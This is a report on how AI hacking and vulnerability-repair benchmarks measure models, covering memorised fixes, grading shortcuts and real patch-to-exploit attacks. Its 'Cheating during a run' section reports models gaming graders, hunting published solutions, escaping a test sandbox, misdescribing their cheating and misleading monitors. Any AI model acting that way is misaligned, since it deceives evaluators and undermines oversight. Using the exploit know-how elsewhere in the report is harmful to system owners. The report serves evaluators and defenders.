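### What PatchBench measured

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of memorised answers, based on patches written by AI models. The study started with 300 tasks from SEC-bench, in which the model has to repair a known flaw in a C or C++ program. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of them. Shen and colleagues suspected that the model had learned some of the fixes in training.

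To test this, they compared each patch with the maintainers' fix, using a similarity score called DiffBLEU:

$$\text{DiffBLEU} = 0.3\,B + 0.3\,B_w + 0.2\,S + 0.2\,F$$

*B* measures how many short sequences of code the two diffs share, and *B<sub>w</sub>* does the same but gives more weight to the programming language's keywords. *S* compares the structure of the surrounding code, and *F* compares how data moves through it. The score distinguishes added lines from removed lines. It ignores comments, so a model can't hide a copied fix by rewording them.

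Shen and colleagues counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. They chose this threshold using 100 patches that three researchers had labelled as similar or not similar to the real fix, then checked it on another 100. None of the patches above the threshold were wrongly flagged, and only 1.1% of those below it were similar.

| Model | Flagged when the model worked alone | Flagged when it worked as an agent |
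|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

A model working alone saw only the faulty function and some related definitions. An agent had the whole project, the crash report and the PoC, and could test its patch. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model recall the fix.

A simpler explanation, though, is that agents may just find the right fix more often, and right fixes tend to look alike. Anyone who repairs the chat server's parser properly will probably put the "+ 4" back, whether or not they have seen the original patch. The validation can't settle this, because the researchers labelled whether patches were similar, not whether they were copied. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace a patch to a model's training data, which the companies don't publish.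 The 25% is the share of patches that closely match the real fix, and memory may account for only some of them. A model could also remember where the mistake was but write the repair differently, and the score could miss this. Testing the same agents on fixes published after their training would help separate memory from skill.

Shen and colleagues then built their own benchmark, also called PatchBench, with 213 tasks designed to make old fixes useless. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. The share of flagged patches fell to between 0% and 1.4%. But they had also chosen flaws that were harder to locate, and about 40% of the patches changed entirely different parts of the code from the reference fix. Those patches would have scored low even if memory had played no part in the earlier results.

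The pass rates suggest that the high scores didn't require memorised fixes. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original PoC on 97.2% of the new tasks, nearly the same rate as on SEC-bench, although none of its patches closely matched the reference fix.

### Silencing the crash

Another shortcut helps explain that pass rate. A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program stopped, and an agent can add a check to one of them without finding the cause. On SEC-bench, 81% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed one of those functions. On the 92 tasks where the maintainers fixed the bug outside those functions, 64% of the patches still changed one of them.

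One such flaw was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a program passed too many values at once, the compiler failed to pack them into a list, and a later part of mruby crashed because it expected one. The maintainers fixed the compiler. The agent added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped the PoC from crashing mruby, but a similar operation still crashed and some inputs gave wrong results without an error.

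PatchBench therefore uses only flaws whose fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, and it grades patches more strictly. Fuzzers generate more inputs that trigger the same flaw, typically a few dozen, and the patch must prevent all of them from triggering it. The patched program must also give the same output as a correctly repaired one on harmless inputs and pass the project's own tests.

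Across 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original PoC, but only 45.3% passed every check. For Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 97.2% and 59.2%. The stricter grading also changed the ranking. In the same agent harness, GPT-5 stopped far more PoCs than Gemini 3.5 Flash (96.2% against 77.9%) but passed every check on slightly fewer tasks. Shen and colleagues reviewed accepted patches from two of the agents and found that about 7% still left the cause partly unrepaired.

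### Whether memory helps with exploits

The PatchBench result probably applies only partly to exploitation. A model that has memorised a fix still has to write the attack, and there are fewer public exploits than public fixes to learn from. The risk of memorised answers is greatest in collections such as Google's kernelCTF, whose entries include working exploits and detailed write-ups.

There is little direct evidence on memorisation. Pu and colleagues found no significant drop in success on kernelCTF flaws fixed after their models' training, but they tested for crashes, not exploits. GPT-6 Astra scored far lower on newer V8 flaws than on ExploitBench, but the newer test was also harder in other ways.

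Models can write some exploits without having seen one for the same flaw. Cheng and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 12 attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain, all reported after the model's training data ended. It succeeded on all 12 when given eight attempts at each. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview wrote an unusually reliable exploit for one V8 flaw using a technique that, according to Lee, nobody had described publicly for that flaw. Neither result shows how much memorisation raises scores on older flaws.

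ExploitGym's model judge rejects an attempt that reproduces a known public exploit. This check works best when the tested model downloads the exploit, because the download appears in the record. If the tested model writes the same exploit from memory, the record may look much like original work.

### What each remedy costs

The most direct remedy is to use only flaws disclosed after a model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data ends. Few flaws qualify, and the set goes out of date with every new model. *Ulysses* (2026), which presents a system for writing web exploits, applies this rule to its benchmark, which has just 25 tasks. giovannigatti (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, used 20 flaws in Python projects and estimated that telling similar models apart would take about 700.

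Maintainers often publish a fix before the vulnerability is disclosed, and giovannigatti notes that the gap can be months or longer. The date of the fix is therefore a safer cutoff than the date of the advisory.

New tasks have also had less checking. Five of giovannigatti's security tests rejected valid repairs, and correcting them raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points. giovannigatti also gave the models no command line, to keep them from searching the project history. Two models from the company Poolside tried to use one in 22 of their 120 runs, sometimes wasting several turns, so the precaution may have lowered their scores.

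Shen and colleagues consider handmade flaws, like those in the AI Cyber Challenge, too expensive to produce in large numbers. Once the organisers publish them, the next generation of models may also train on them.

Removing commit messages and tests from a diff is easy, but it makes the task less realistic, because an attacker who studies a public fix can normally read both. It also doesn't rule out memorised answers, because a model trained on the project's code may recognise the fix from the code alone.

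Renaming and rewriting the code makes recognition harder. In PatchBench, Shen and colleagues reversed each fix to recreate the flaw, then searched for the newest version of the project in which the reversed fix still applied and the PoC still worked. Software then renamed variables, reordered code and rewrote loops around the flaw. In the chat server, `length + 4 <= 64` might become `64 >= 4 + size`. People had to repair the rewrites that broke the program and prepare a correct fix for every task. The old patch no longer applies, but a model that has memorised that the parser didn't count the header can still use that information. The altered code may also be harder to read than code a programmer would write, so a lower score on it doesn't necessarily mean the model had relied on memory.

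Private test sets keep the exact tasks and graders out of training data. CAISI, for example, uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench that combines some of the public tasks with private ones. But outsiders can't check private tasks. Ding and Wu could find CyberGym's mismatched descriptions and incomplete fixes only because the benchmark was public. Keeping a test private also doesn't help much if it uses famous flaws.

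Harmless changes can act as decoys. Suppose a cleanup drops the "+ 4" from the parser, but an earlier routine now rejects any message over 60 bytes. A model that reports an overflow may be repeating a remembered answer or may have read only the diff. Either way, it has failed to check the rest of the program. Decoys require more runs, though, and confirming that one is harmless is as hard as confirming that a fix is correct.

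### Known flaws or undisclosed ones

Irregular argues that these remedies don't go far enough for the strongest models. When a flaw is already public, a model may succeed partly by recalling it, and the score doesn't show how much came from recall and how much from reasoning and exploit-writing. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark therefore gives models real phones, databases and other systems with no planted flaw and no suggested route. Most of its challenges have no published answer to remember. The model has to reach a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, and proves it has done so by obtaining a hidden string.

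Irregular itself acknowledges that known flaws make tests repeatable and let evaluators know the difficulty in advance. With an undisclosed flaw, the evaluator must guess the difficulty beforehand and revise the guess after seeing what the models do. A model's failure is also hard to interpret, because there may be no usable flaw to find.

Comparing results over time is also difficult. Once someone discloses a flaw that a model found, it becomes an N-day, and later models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Irregular warns against comparing one model's result from June with another's from September, even on the same set of challenges. Two models tested on CyberGym a year apart have at least faced the same task, but the later one may have been trained on the answer.

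Regression-style tasks would lose much of their method if they used only undisclosed flaws. Differential grading needs a second build without the flaw, and no one has yet produced a fix for a flaw that is still unknown. FrontierCyber measures whether a model can break into a system by any route, whereas a regression-style task measures whether it understands a particular change. Irregular keeps some older software with known flaws in its benchmark and labels those challenges separately, which seems sensible.

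### Cheating during a run

A model can also cheat by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. In CVE-Bench, a grader checks the target server for a certain effect, such as a failure to respond. One task required GPT-4o to exploit a flaw that sends the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this. CAISI found that five models had bypassed the intended flaw on at least one of 15 tasks. In ExploitGym, models obtained many flags through unintended flaws, which is a related problem, although those attacks were real.

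Attempts to cheat are more common than successes. CAISI found that all 14 models it examined had tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none of the guesses worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its security tests. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the grading software. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of cases. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried.

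In the most elaborate known case, OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment in July 2026 and took ExploitGym solutions from the company Hugging Face, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents also spent days trying to trick the scorer.

Evaluators look for cheating by checking transcripts, the records of everything a model wrote and did. AISI has a language model read each transcript and flag suspicious actions. It tested this monitor on known examples of cheating to estimate how many the monitor misses, and it treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds. People also review the transcripts behind AISI's published scores, and AISI knows of no successful cheating in those results.

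Asking the model is less reliable. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention cheating, and it can mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed a serious incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

That incident shows why these tests need strict network isolation. In September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The prompts had said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four cases.

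## How these tasks differ from capture-the-flag challenges

Evaluators mostly gave models capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges before they started giving them diffs. These challenges come from hacking competitions, which Anthropic says range from beginners' contests for high-school students to expert events with large cash prizes. An organiser builds a small system with a deliberate weakness, and players must exploit it to find and submit a hidden string called the flag.

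The invented chat server would make a decent beginner's challenge. The organiser could write about a hundred lines of server code with the short length check, put the administrator record right after the buffer, and have the server show the flag to administrators. The 62-byte message would then win the flag. Other challenges involve no overflow. The player may have to decrypt a message whose author misused a cipher, get past a website's login page, or work out what a compiled program does.

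### The main tests and their current scores

Cybench has 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Cybench's makers chose challenges that were recent in 2024 and varied widely in difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* also describes a guided mode that splits each challenge into subtasks. NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges from NYU's annual student competition, and OpenAI long used a filtered subset of them.

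AISI has its own suite of 96 "narrow" tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest level suits someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest typically requires at least ten years in the field.

The strongest models score close to the maximum on all three. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. According to Kouremetis's *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Anthropic then reported pass rates near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the test saturated, meaning it can no longer show much improvement. The five cyber tests Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in July 2026 did not include Cybench.

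GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on the hardest part of OpenAI's set, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. OpenAI gives credit for a challenge if any of 12 attempts succeeds, so this score isn't the model's success rate on the first try. A model that solves a challenge only a quarter of the time would get credit for it about 97% of the time. OpenAI retired the set in September 2026 because it was saturated.

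AISI's six longest tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same for the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI normally keeps this limit because, without it, the best models fail too rarely for AISI to estimate the task length at which they start to fail.

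AI models still have room to improve on some CTF tests. In July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, the best score on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult challenges, was 70.5%, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests by the training company Hack The Box, the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, although teams using AI were faster.

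New tests may not stay difficult for long either. OpenAI's September tests included SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what compiled programs do, a classic CTF skill. Its 262 files come from 19 privately written programs, so the answers should not have been in the training data. Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

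### What the differences do to a score

| | CTF challenge | Regression-style task |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the flaw | An organiser plants it for players to find | Usually a programmer's accident |
| Size of the code | Often one small program | Tens of thousands to millions of lines |
| Guaranteed solution | Yes, unless the challenge is broken | Usually for a PoC, often not for an exploit |
| Starting hint | A category, a title and a short description | A code change, sometimes with its message |
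| Proof of success | The flag | Different behaviour on two builds, or a demonstrated capability |
| Public answers | Players' write-ups | The fix, and sometimes an exploit |
| Skills | Cryptography, web attacks, reverse engineering, memory errors and more | Reading changes to real code, mostly for memory errors |

CTF authors want players to find the flaw, so anything odd in a challenge is probably a clue. A high score shows that a model can recognise and carry out a known kind of trick. It is weaker evidence that the model would notice a dropped "+ 4" in a routine-looking code tidy-up. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* calls challenges borrowed from competitions "often unrealistic". But because they are deliberately designed, failures are easier to interpret. If a model fails a challenge built around one misuse of a cipher, the evaluator knows fairly well what it couldn't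 do. A test built from historical flaws includes whatever mistakes programmers happened to make, so a failure can have many causes.

The larger the codebase, the more of it a model has to leave unread. It can read a hundred-line server in full, but the projects in the AI Cyber Challenge ranged from 16,000 lines in libexif, a library for photo data, to 4.9 million in Wireshark. A diff makes the search much shorter, so a regression-style task in Wireshark isn't hundreds of times harder than one in libexif. The model still has to decide which unchanged code matters, which a small CTF program hardly tests. Work on real code can also uncover flaws that nobody knew about, and finding them is useful outside the competition, unlike finding an unintended solution to a CTF challenge. According to *SoK*, the seven teams in the final found 25 such flaws in ten projects.

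A CTF player knows that a solution exists and that giving up is always a mistake. An attacker with a real flaw has no such guarantee, so deciding when to stop is part of the skill. CTF scores are also easier to interpret because a perfect score is possible in principle, which is probably not true of ExploitGym. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that they think only 60–70% of its flaws can be exploited to run code, even with the mitigations off. If they are right, Astra's 42.4% is well over half of what any model could achieve. PoC tests such as CyberGym, whose builders kept only flaws they could trigger themselves, differ less from CTFs in this respect.

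Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and regression-style tasks both give hints. A CTF label such as "cryptography" rules out most approaches, and the title is often a pun on the solution. A security fix reveals more about where the flaw is, though developers write fixes to repair the program, not to help an attacker. The change that introduced the flaw reveals the least. Scores on these tests don't measure how well a model finds flaws without a hint.

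Flags are easy to grade because checking one only requires comparing two strings. But a correct flag doesn't show how the model got it, so ExploitGym also needs a model judge. Differential grading ties success more closely to one flaw.

Published answers are a problem for both kinds of task. CTF players publish their solutions, often within days of a competition. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 security tasks and found that 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. Without those passes, the average score fell from 41.5% to 26.1%. CAISI had found cheating in only 0.3% of its Cybench records, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the set-up. Regression-style tasks are affected too. OpenAI describes an ExploitBench task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different public flaw and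 used that one to run code.

Cheating and memorized solutions don't fully explain the rise in CTF scores. Irregular keeps a private set of short tasks designed not to overlap with public ones. On the hard tasks in this set, leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn, around the time Cybench scores jumped. Better agent harnesses contributed to this rise, but published solutions can't have, because the tasks are private.

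### What each kind of test does well

CTFs cover a much wider range of security skills than regression-style tasks. AISI's narrow tasks include cryptography, web attacks and reverse engineering, and The Decoder lists unpacking disguised malware among the advanced ones. Most large regression-style collections draw on OSS-Fuzz or a few heavily tested programs, and mostly contain memory errors. A model could therefore score 90% on CyberGym and still be unable to break a badly designed cipher.

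Regression-style tasks don't have to be this narrow. A code change can weaken encryption or remove a permission check just as easily as it can break a length check. SecPRBench includes logic errors, and the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge fell into 34 classes of weakness, including some that let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder or run unauthorised commands. But each flaw that doesn't cause a crash needs its own check, so task builders tend to avoid such flaws.

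CTFs also take little work to build. Evaluators don't have to get an old version of the software running or find the fix, and they can write a new challenge if they worry about memorised answers. Human performance is easier to measure too. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, which let it report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Regression-style benchmarks rarely have such human baselines, so it is hard to say how long a good professional would need to match a result such as triggering 56 of 100 Linux flaws.

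CTFs can't replace tasks that require reading real code changes. A maintainer learns little from a perfect Cybench score about whether a model can review tomorrow's commits, or how soon someone could attack servers that lack today's patch. Regression-style tasks have awkward builds and imperfect grading, but they are worth using to answer those questions.

### Tests that fall in between

Some CTF challenges are almost regression-style tasks. In "oob", from the 2019 StarCTF competition, players received Chrome's V8 engine and a short diff that added an array function that could read or write one element past the array's end. As in a regression-style task, the solver sees a change that introduces a flaw into a large real program. But this change does nothing else, so players don't have to work out whether it is flawed, and the challenge tests exploitation far more than code review.

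Google's v8CTF and kernelCTF resemble capture-the-flag challenges only in name and in how entrants prove success, which is by taking a flag from a machine that Google runs. The targets are real software, V8 and the Linux kernel, with no planted flaws and no guarantee that an attack is possible. Google pays for working exploits, including those that use flaws already public, so many entries are N-day exploits. Pu and colleagues built a regression-style test from kernelCTF results by giving models the fixes for the flaws.

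The AI Cyber Challenge mixed the two as well. *SoK* describes three of its planted flaws as "CTF-style backdoors", one each in curl, systemd and Commons Compress, a Java library for compressed files. Each contained a "flag" string that marked it as a backdoor. According to *SoK*, this made the flaws easy to patch, because a model only had to delete the marked code. The label could also have helped a model find the flaw, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The backdoors in curl and Commons Compress were hard to trigger, and the ordinary fuzzer missed them, because they required a strictly structured input and the solution to a mathematical condition.

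OpenAI's Sandbox Bench puts flags behind real software similar to what OpenAI uses internally. It has 22 "CTF-style" challenges, and all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. The challenges are graded like a CTF but use the kind of flaws found in ordinary software, and they don't start from a code change. The label "CTF" is therefore a poor guide to how realistic a test is, and it is more useful to know who made the flaw and what the model received.

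### Whether the two kinds rank models alike

There is little data comparing these tasks with capture-the-flag challenges. The most direct comparison comes from CAISI, which ran four models on both CTF-Archive and ExploitBench. The ExploitBench figures are the average share of the 16 capabilities that each model achieved.

| Model | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
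| Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% |

The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, except that the top two swap places. GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by only about 5 points on CTF-Archive, with a standard error of roughly 4, so the two may be equal there. The gaps between models differ more than the order does. GPT-5.5 is 22 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on CTF-Archive, but on ExploitBench it is barely ahead of Opus 4.8 and 16.5 points behind Mythos Preview. Anyone relying on the CTF scores alone would have badly underestimated Mythos Preview's lead at exploiting V8.

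This doesn't show that the format is responsible. ExploitBench covers only V8, and a regression-style test on other software could well produce a different order, as ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks did for the top two.

AISI's tests at first seemed to show the same swap. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 slightly outperformed Mythos Preview on isolated expert-level tasks. But AISI later received a stronger version of Mythos Preview, so the report probably compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker one. Epoch AI says people disagreed about the two models because of these early versions and because many of the first tests were close to saturated. When two models both score near 100%, their order is mostly noise. The gap became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

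Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similarly narrow gap between two later models on short tasks. Astra averaged 100% in finding and exploiting flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85%, so Astra had no room for a larger lead. FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, left more room, and Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges there as Sol. FrontierCyber isn't regression-style, so this is evidence about short set tasks in general and not about code changes.

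Four models are far too few to say how closely results on the two kinds of test match. A better study would run a dozen models released at different times on CTF challenges about memory errors and on real memory errors in similar programs. If the rankings still differed, subject matter could not explain the difference.

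## What the scores say about real attacks and defence

### Reading a score

Two models can have the same average success rate and pose quite different threats. Suppose one model always triggers half of the flaws in a test and never triggers the rest, while another triggers every flaw in half of its attempts. Both average 50%. If the tester counts a flaw as solved when any of three attempts succeeds, the first model still scores 50% but the second scores 87.5%, because a model with success rate *p* has this chance of at least one success in *k* attempts:

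$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Pu and colleagues' Linux system was closer to the first kind, since further attempts soon stopped adding flaws.

For an attacker, the best of several attempts is usually the right measure, since an attacker who fails on their own machine loses only time and money. The average is the right measure for a maintainer who has a model review each change once.

Small tests are also imprecise. In the first Firefox test by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview triggered 14 of 18 flaws and Opus 4.8 triggered 11. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that reasonably fit such a result. With *n* flaws, an observed success rate *p̂* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

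$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The intervals are about 55% to 91% for Mythos Preview and 39% to 80% for Opus 4.8. They overlap, but both models faced the same flaws, so a flaw-by-flaw comparison is more sensitive. The clearest case would be Mythos Preview triggering every flaw that Opus 4.8 did plus three more. Even then, two equally good models would produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time, so one such test can't firmly rank them. With the same success rates on 180 flaws, the intervals would be 71% to 83% and 54% to 68%, and the ranking would be fairly safe.

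Xiao and colleagues ran each model 50 more times on every flaw. This shows how reliable a model is on those 18 flaws, but not how well it would do on others.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, and tasks from one project are not. A model that has worked out how a program reads its input has a head start on every flaw in that program. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tasks by

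$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where *m* is the number of tasks per project and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a project are, from 0 to 1. Take a test with 200 flaws, 20 from each of ten projects. If *ρ* is 0.2, the test is only about as informative as 42 independent flaws. All 18 Firefox flaws came from one engine, so no correction can say how well the results carry over to other software.

CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 uses two kinds of error bars. Its chart of overall cyber ability shows 95% intervals, while its chart of individual benchmarks shows standard errors, which are only about half as wide. If two standard-error bars just touch, equally good models would still differ by at least that much about 16% of the time. The overall chart uses a scale on which 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model that rises 400 points from a 50% success rate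 reaches 91%.

Cost per success should include the failed runs. Mythos Preview's main ExploitBench test cost about $25,000, at $204 a run with three runs on each of 41 flaws. That is almost $700 for each of the 37 flaws the model triggered, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 it exploited to run code. Haiku 4.5's whole test cost about $100, or about $20 for each of the five flaws it triggered. Haiku 4.5 is therefore cheaper for someone who only wants a few easy crashes, but it produced no exploits.

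Time to success means little unless it is compared with the patch gap. An exploit that takes two days to build is too late for a service that updates within a day, but leaves plenty of time to attack a router that goes months without new firmware.

### An open model against Firefox

In October 2026, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether a model could exploit a flaw before a real patch gap closed. They used GLM 5.3, an *open-weight* model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

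Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla words these fixes like ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws. For each Firefox version, GLM 5.3 received the browser, a few simple tools and whatever was public on that version's release day. It started with an instruction to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, then worked alone to pick out the changes that mattered for security and choose which flaws to combine.

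The goal was a web page that reads a file from the visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. It had 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours.

In one attempt, the model spotted an upcoming fix for a memory error and used the flaw to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still kept it from reaching the file, so the model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages to the exploit until loading the page was enough to reach the file.

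Every attack on the most recent versions also needed a second, previously unpublished flaw. KIberblick reports that GLM 5.3 found this flaw again in every attempt, and that only this flaw turned limited control of the browser into access to files. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks "at least substantially more difficult", but it is not known whether GLM 5.3 could compromise 159.0.

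Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, or at least $16,700 for each of the six versions. This included preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker could probably skip some of this work because they wouldn't need to hide later information from the model, but their first exploit would still cost more than $1,000.

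Six successes out of six give a Wilson interval of 61% to 100%. Even that range is too narrow, because the attacks on the most recent versions relied on the same unpublished flaw. If Mozilla had fixed it a month earlier, several of the six might have failed.

The Firefox experiment tested skills that benchmark scores don't measure. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. Both benchmarks give the model a flaw to exploit, but in the Firefox experiment the model had to find useful fixes among disguised ones, judge which could work together, and get through a complete browser's defences before the next release.

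Results on a benchmark can differ widely from results against a real target. GLM 5.3 ranks high on ExploitBench, whose flaws all come from Chrome's JavaScript engine, but similar attacks on the complete browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

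The experiment left out luring victims to the page and avoiding detection, which are both parts of a real attack. Xiao and colleagues, whose own tests had the same limits, point out that finding targets, delivering an exploit and staying hidden all take time and resources. They also argue that writing the exploit used to be the step most limited by scarce expertise. If so, the experiment covers the most important step, though not a whole campaign. Ament and colleagues also have not tested open-weight models on fixes in compiled software, where Mythos Preview succeeded on Windows.

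### What attackers have done

Google's security analysts reported in November 2026 that attackers were already doing something similar. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which the analysts found on a server that its operators had left exposed. It connected several AI agents to both commercial and locally run language models. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, it worked in a loop:

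1. It continuously compared the code of widely used software before and after each patch.
2. It inferred from the difference what the patch had repaired.
3. It drafted an exploit.
4. It ran the exploit automatically.

The AI framework described in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) was doing a regression-style task with real targets and no grader. Comments in the code were in Russian, and data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Riley notes that Google had written only two months earlier that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

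How well exploit_agent worked is less clear. Google says that attackers used such systems to automate finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time", so the system evidently did run. The server also held data stolen from victims, but the operators could have stolen it by other means. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the server contained scripts for guessing passwords and for installing *webshells*, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. Neither the stolen data nor the attackers' label, "auto-exploitation", shows how many of the AI-written exploits worked. Otto describes an attack run "end-to-end" by AI, which goes further than Google's quoted words, since those cover only the discovery and exploitation of flaws.

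Exploit_agent targeted web applications, so a score on CyberGym or ExploitBench, which mostly test memory errors, is rather indirect evidence about this kind of attack. A BountyBench score is more direct evidence because that benchmark includes flaws in web platforms.

Other cases give better evidence of success, though the role of AI in them is less certain. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software before a fix existed. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of the public disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a security company that tracked the campaign, believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits. In one case, they went from initial access to full control of an organisation's network within minutes.

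Many AI-written exploits don't work. After developers patched two flaws in the web programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most of them failed and were probably AI-generated. Differential grading catches such failures, and anyone who counted published exploits without running them would greatly overestimate the attackers. However, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that intruders used the PHP flaws to reach password data at a European government body, and that there were signs they had used AI agents.

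Google counted 22 zero-days under attack in August 2026, up from about 11 per month earlier in the year and 8 per month in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. That may well be true, but the zero-day count is weak evidence about N-days, and one high month could partly reflect better detection. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on N-days than to hunt for zero-days, because a patch narrows down the code the model has to study.

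### What defenders can do

The best time to catch a flaw is before it enters the program, because a flaw that never ships needs no public fix and creates no patch gap. On SecPRBench, a review by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $0.44, and the model explained roughly three-quarters of the real flaws. If 2.28% of changes were flawed, the rate Kato and colleagues found for project-days, 1,000 reviews would cost $440 and catch about 17 flaws. That is about $26 per flaw, far less than the $1,000 for one Firefox attack. Programmers' time is the larger expense, since someone has to read every false alarm.

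Reviewing code before it is merged doesn't help with flaws in software that is already in use. The simplest defence against those flaws is to ship fixes faster. Firefox and Chrome both now release updates every week.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose a project releases every *T* days, a fix becomes public at a random moment in that cycle, and an attacker needs *t* days to build an exploit. If *t* is shorter than *T*, attackers have a working exploit before the release for an average of

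$$\frac{(T-t)^2}{2T}\ \text{days}.$$

| Release cycle | Exploit takes 2 days | Exploit takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 12.1 days | 13.5 days |
| One week | 1.8 days | 3.0 days |
| One day | None | 3 hours |

Moving from a four-week to a weekly release cycle removes most of the exposure, even if attackers become four times faster. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each fix goes into the next release and that every user installs it at once. Many fixes wait in test versions first, so Ament and colleagues recommend moving them to the stable version more quickly. However, some fixes are incomplete or introduce new errors, and a hurried team has less time to notice.

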